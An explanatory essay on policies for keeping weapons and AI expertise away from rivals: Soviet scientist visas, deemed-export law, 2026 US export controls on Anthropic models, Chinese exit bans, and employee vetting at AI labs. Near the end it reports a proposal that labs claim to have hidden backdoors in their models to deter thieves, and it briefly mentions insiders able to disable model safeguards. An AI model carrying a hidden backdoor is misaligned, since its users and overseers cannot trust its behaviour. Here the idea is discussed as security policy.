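The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* became law on October 24 of that year, nine days after Russian police stopped the first group of engineers from Miass at the airport. It offered permanent residence in the United States to as many as 750 scientists and engineers from the former Soviet states, not counting their spouses and children. They did not need the job offer from an American employer that this kind of visa normally required.

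Officials had trouble deciding who qualified. According to the Immigration and Naturalization Service's *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1995), Congress meant the visas for people whose skills clearly applied to weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary engineer from a nuclear power plant did not qualify, but a medical researcher who had developed an agent usable in biological warfare might.

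At first, applicants needed testimony from two recognized experts or an American official. Some of the best-qualified scientists could not get it, because people in their countries risked punishment for discussing defense work. The service also received statements that credited unqualified people with weapons expertise. In October 1995 it began letting officials check an applicant's claims with agencies such as the Defense Department and the CIA, but the program had only a year left.

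About 300 of the 750 visas were still unused when the program expired. The roughly 450 scientists who received one were about 1 percent of the senior weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union, if GAO's range for the total is right. Congress revived the program in September 2002 for another four years and raised the limit to 950. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005) set out the rules for this second round, but the rules took effect only 16 months before the final deadline. Congress has not renewed the program since, so weapons scientists can no longer use it.

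The visas cost the American government very little. Each applicant paid a $190 filing fee, and the immigration service put total fees for the 500 remaining places at $95,000. Visas also last longer than grants. The main burden fell on the home country, which permanently lost a trained scientist.

Visas and grants therefore worked against each other. In the second round, visa applicants had to ask the State Department's coordinator for the science centers for a letter confirming their expertise. The same office thus helped pay some scientists to stay in Russia and vouched for others who wanted to leave. For Washington this was consistent, since either choice kept the scientist away from Iran. But keeping talent in Russia was one of the Moscow center's aims, and a much larger visa program would probably have made the Russian government less willing to let its scientists take part. It could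 also have hurt the colleagues left behind if their project lost the leader whose reputation had won the grant.

### Recruiting for one's own weapons programs

The best-known precedent for moving weapons experts abroad had a different purpose. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) describes Operation Paperclip, a secret program that brought more than 1,600 of Nazi Germany's scientists and engineers to the United States after the Second World War to work on rockets and on chemical and biological weapons. In one Soviet operation, troops forced about 3,000 German specialists and their families onto trains heading east. By the late 1940s, hundreds of Germans were working on the Soviet nuclear program at a secret institute near Sukhumi, in Georgia.

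Each superpower wanted to keep the German specialists from the other, but it also wanted them to go on making weapons, which was the opposite of redirection. Neither side managed to deny the other much, since there were enough specialists for both. The Americans also had to overlook what some of their recruits had done for Hitler.

Shutting experts out can send their knowledge to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had served on the American government's Scientific Advisory Board. In 1955 the United States expelled him after a false accusation of espionage, and he went on to found China's missile program. A country can lose a great deal by misjudging one person, though a single case doesn't establish how often this happens.

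Rehman thinks the West made a similar mistake more recently. More than 100,000 IT specialists left Russia soon after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Biden administration proposed dropping some visa requirements for Russians with advanced degrees in fields such as AI, but most of the specialists settled in Central Asia, Georgia or Armenia, largely because Western governments would not give them visas. Russia has since lured some back by offering cheap mortgages and draft exemptions in return for work on military research. Rehman does not say how many returned.

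### When telling a colleague counts as an export

American export law can treat a conversation as an export. If a company in California explains a controlled chipmaking process to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law regards this as an export to China, even if the engineer never leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, explains the procedure in its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). The rule covers "technology" and source code, the human-readable form of a program. A company can release either to a foreign person by talking, handing over a document, or letting the person inspect equipment that reveals how it works. The company needs a license if it would need one to send the same technology or source code to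 the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

Each application covers one person and must include a résumé that explains every gap in the person's work and education, and a plan for keeping the technology from others who lack permission. The bureau's policy is to approve the license unless there is an unacceptable risk that the technology will be diverted. The employer then reports once a year on the person's job and immigration status. If the person has left, the employer must say whether they now work abroad, if it knows, and then it can stop reporting.

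The rule has wide exemptions. It does not apply to permanent residents or, according to the bureau's web page *Deemed Exports*, to research that scientists ordinarily publish. The OpenAI engineer now awaiting trial over a hidden recorder had a green card, according to the Washington Post report *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI therefore would not have needed a license to tell him anything. The rule also cannot stop a North Korean who applies under a stolen American identity, because the employer does not know it is hiring a foreigner.

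### How far the export rules reach into AI

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put certain model weights on the list of controlled technology. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly tightens controls on chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the category for model weights has been removed.

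In between, the government briefly went much further. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person anywhere could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

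Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30 the department withdrew the controls altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model now needed a license, even for a deemed export, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

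The legal basis for the order was doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that someone who types a question into a model never sees its weights or source code. The bureau itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. That weakens an argument the government could make, that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay accepts that giving an employee the weights is probably a release.

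A model's answers may also fall under the rules. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of an employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon. A good answer may give the tester controlled information. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. A company might therefore have to keep its Chinese staff away from such tests, though not from its models in general.

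In late 2026, the deemed-export rule still covers controlled chip technology and perhaps some of what models produce, but the control list has no category for model weights. Commerce could send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic at any time. Foreign researchers have to plan their careers around that possibility, which makes an American job a little less attractive to the people the companies most want.

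### Keeping experts in the country

Exit controls let a government stop its own experts from leaving. They stopped the missile engineers from Miass in 1992. A 1996 Russian law allowed the authorities to keep people who had seen the most sensitive state secrets from traveling abroad for up to five years afterward, and a commission could extend this to ten. The controls suited a weapons complex that kept records of who had seen which secrets. They failed when an employer wanted its staff to travel. Two missile firms, for example, used falsified papers to send people to Iran.

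The secrecy rules also conflicted with the science centers' reliance on foreign trips and colleagues, because scientists whom the state barred from leaving the country could not use a visa.

China has begun to apply such controls to AI. It had long limited travel by executives of state companies and researchers in sensitive fields, but these limits mostly didn't cover private technology companies. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to go abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Bloomberg report, notes that this is not a complete ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

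Separate regulations that took effect on September 15 let Chinese authorities bar citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The Japanese news agency Kyodo, according to RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, reported that the rules were aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. It was unclear how officials would enforce them. The regulations are public, while the reports about families depend on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

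Beijing is trying to keep expertise from the United States, not from rogue actors. Its worries grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the deal. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same Bloomberg report, adds that the limits may push ambitious researchers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Exit controls can therefore cause some of the emigration they are meant to prevent, because it is safest to leave before the government considers you important.

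The travel limits would probably also make it harder for North Korea to recruit a well-known Chinese researcher in person. But they do not stop Chinese companies from publishing their models' weights, which would be more useful to North Korea than most visiting researchers.

### What employers can do

Companies can vet their employees without waiting for a government. Just Security recommends matching the vetting to the harm an employee could do. For most staff, a company would check only immigration status and official blacklists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about regular travel, business interests and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The company would most thoroughly investigate the few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards, and keep checking them after hiring them.

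Need-to-know access, which gives employees only the files and tools their work requires, limits the damage if vetting fails. For AI, Just Security also proposes recording staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce sensitive information that was never in any file.

California law complicates some background checks on job candidates. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told a Senate committee that companies cannot sensibly show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 listed help with vetting as one kind of support that security agencies might offer AI companies. The agencies could withhold the sensitive details and give the company only a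 recommendation.

Employers have less influence after someone leaves, especially in California. British courts are more willing than California's to enforce a ban on joining a competitor. Press reports in April 2025 said that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year so that they could not start work for a rival. This is probably AI's closest equivalent to a redirection stipend, although the recipient does no work and the company is protecting itself from competitors. AI research moves fast enough that much of what the person knows may be out of date after a year.

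The leading AI companies have been slow to take security seriously. Some OpenAI employees complained internally about security before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI has since reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

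### How strict should security be?

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to be secure enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak a model because of their beliefs, but they do not think companies should try to keep out a superpower's best spies. That could take years of intense effort, and it would mean removing the many Chinese researchers at American companies, along with others who could not get a security clearance. Those people would take their skills abroad. The company would also have to move its remaining staff to an isolated site somewhat like Arzamas-16. Hendrycks and colleagues call such measures "ineffective" and "self-destructive," and think they might provoke a rival into sabotaging the project.

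They do want to tighten more ordinary rules, including by changing the law to allow more thorough background checks. They also suggest that a company could announce that it had hidden a backdoor in its models, whether or not it had, to deter thieves from using stolen copies.

A finding cited by Just Security supports their warning about losing staff. As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad. In April 2026 a member of OpenAI's national security team called for a faster route to citizenship for such workers. But officials have considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, and reportedly left the idea out of a June executive order only after companies objected.

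People who want stricter security focus on a different threat. Rehman thinks the contest with China matters most, and that it makes little sense to block chip exports while Chinese companies hire the engineers who know how to use the chips. He would admit many more foreign scientists, but would put those born in China or Russia through a "draconian" naturalization and clearance process. He would let selected researchers bring their extended families, so that a hostile government could not threaten relatives at home. He would also bar American citizens from working for Chinese AI companies.

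Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument about foreign staff if the aim is to keep AI from rogue actors. A Chinese researcher at an American company is very unlikely to go on to work for a terrorist group, and forcing that person out would help China far more than it would hinder North Korea. The choice is harder if the aim is to stay ahead of China, because the same researcher is valuable to the company but might also leak its secrets.

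But theft by China could also help rogue actors, so even people who worry only about terrorists have a reason to care about state espionage. If a Chinese company obtained an American model's weights or methods and used them in an open-weight release, anyone could download the result.

The companies may not yet meet even the more modest standard. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale. Level 3 is roughly what a company needs to stop organized criminals and dishonest insiders, while only level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. If the assessments are right, both camps should want many of the same improvements first, most of which don't require sending foreign researchers home.
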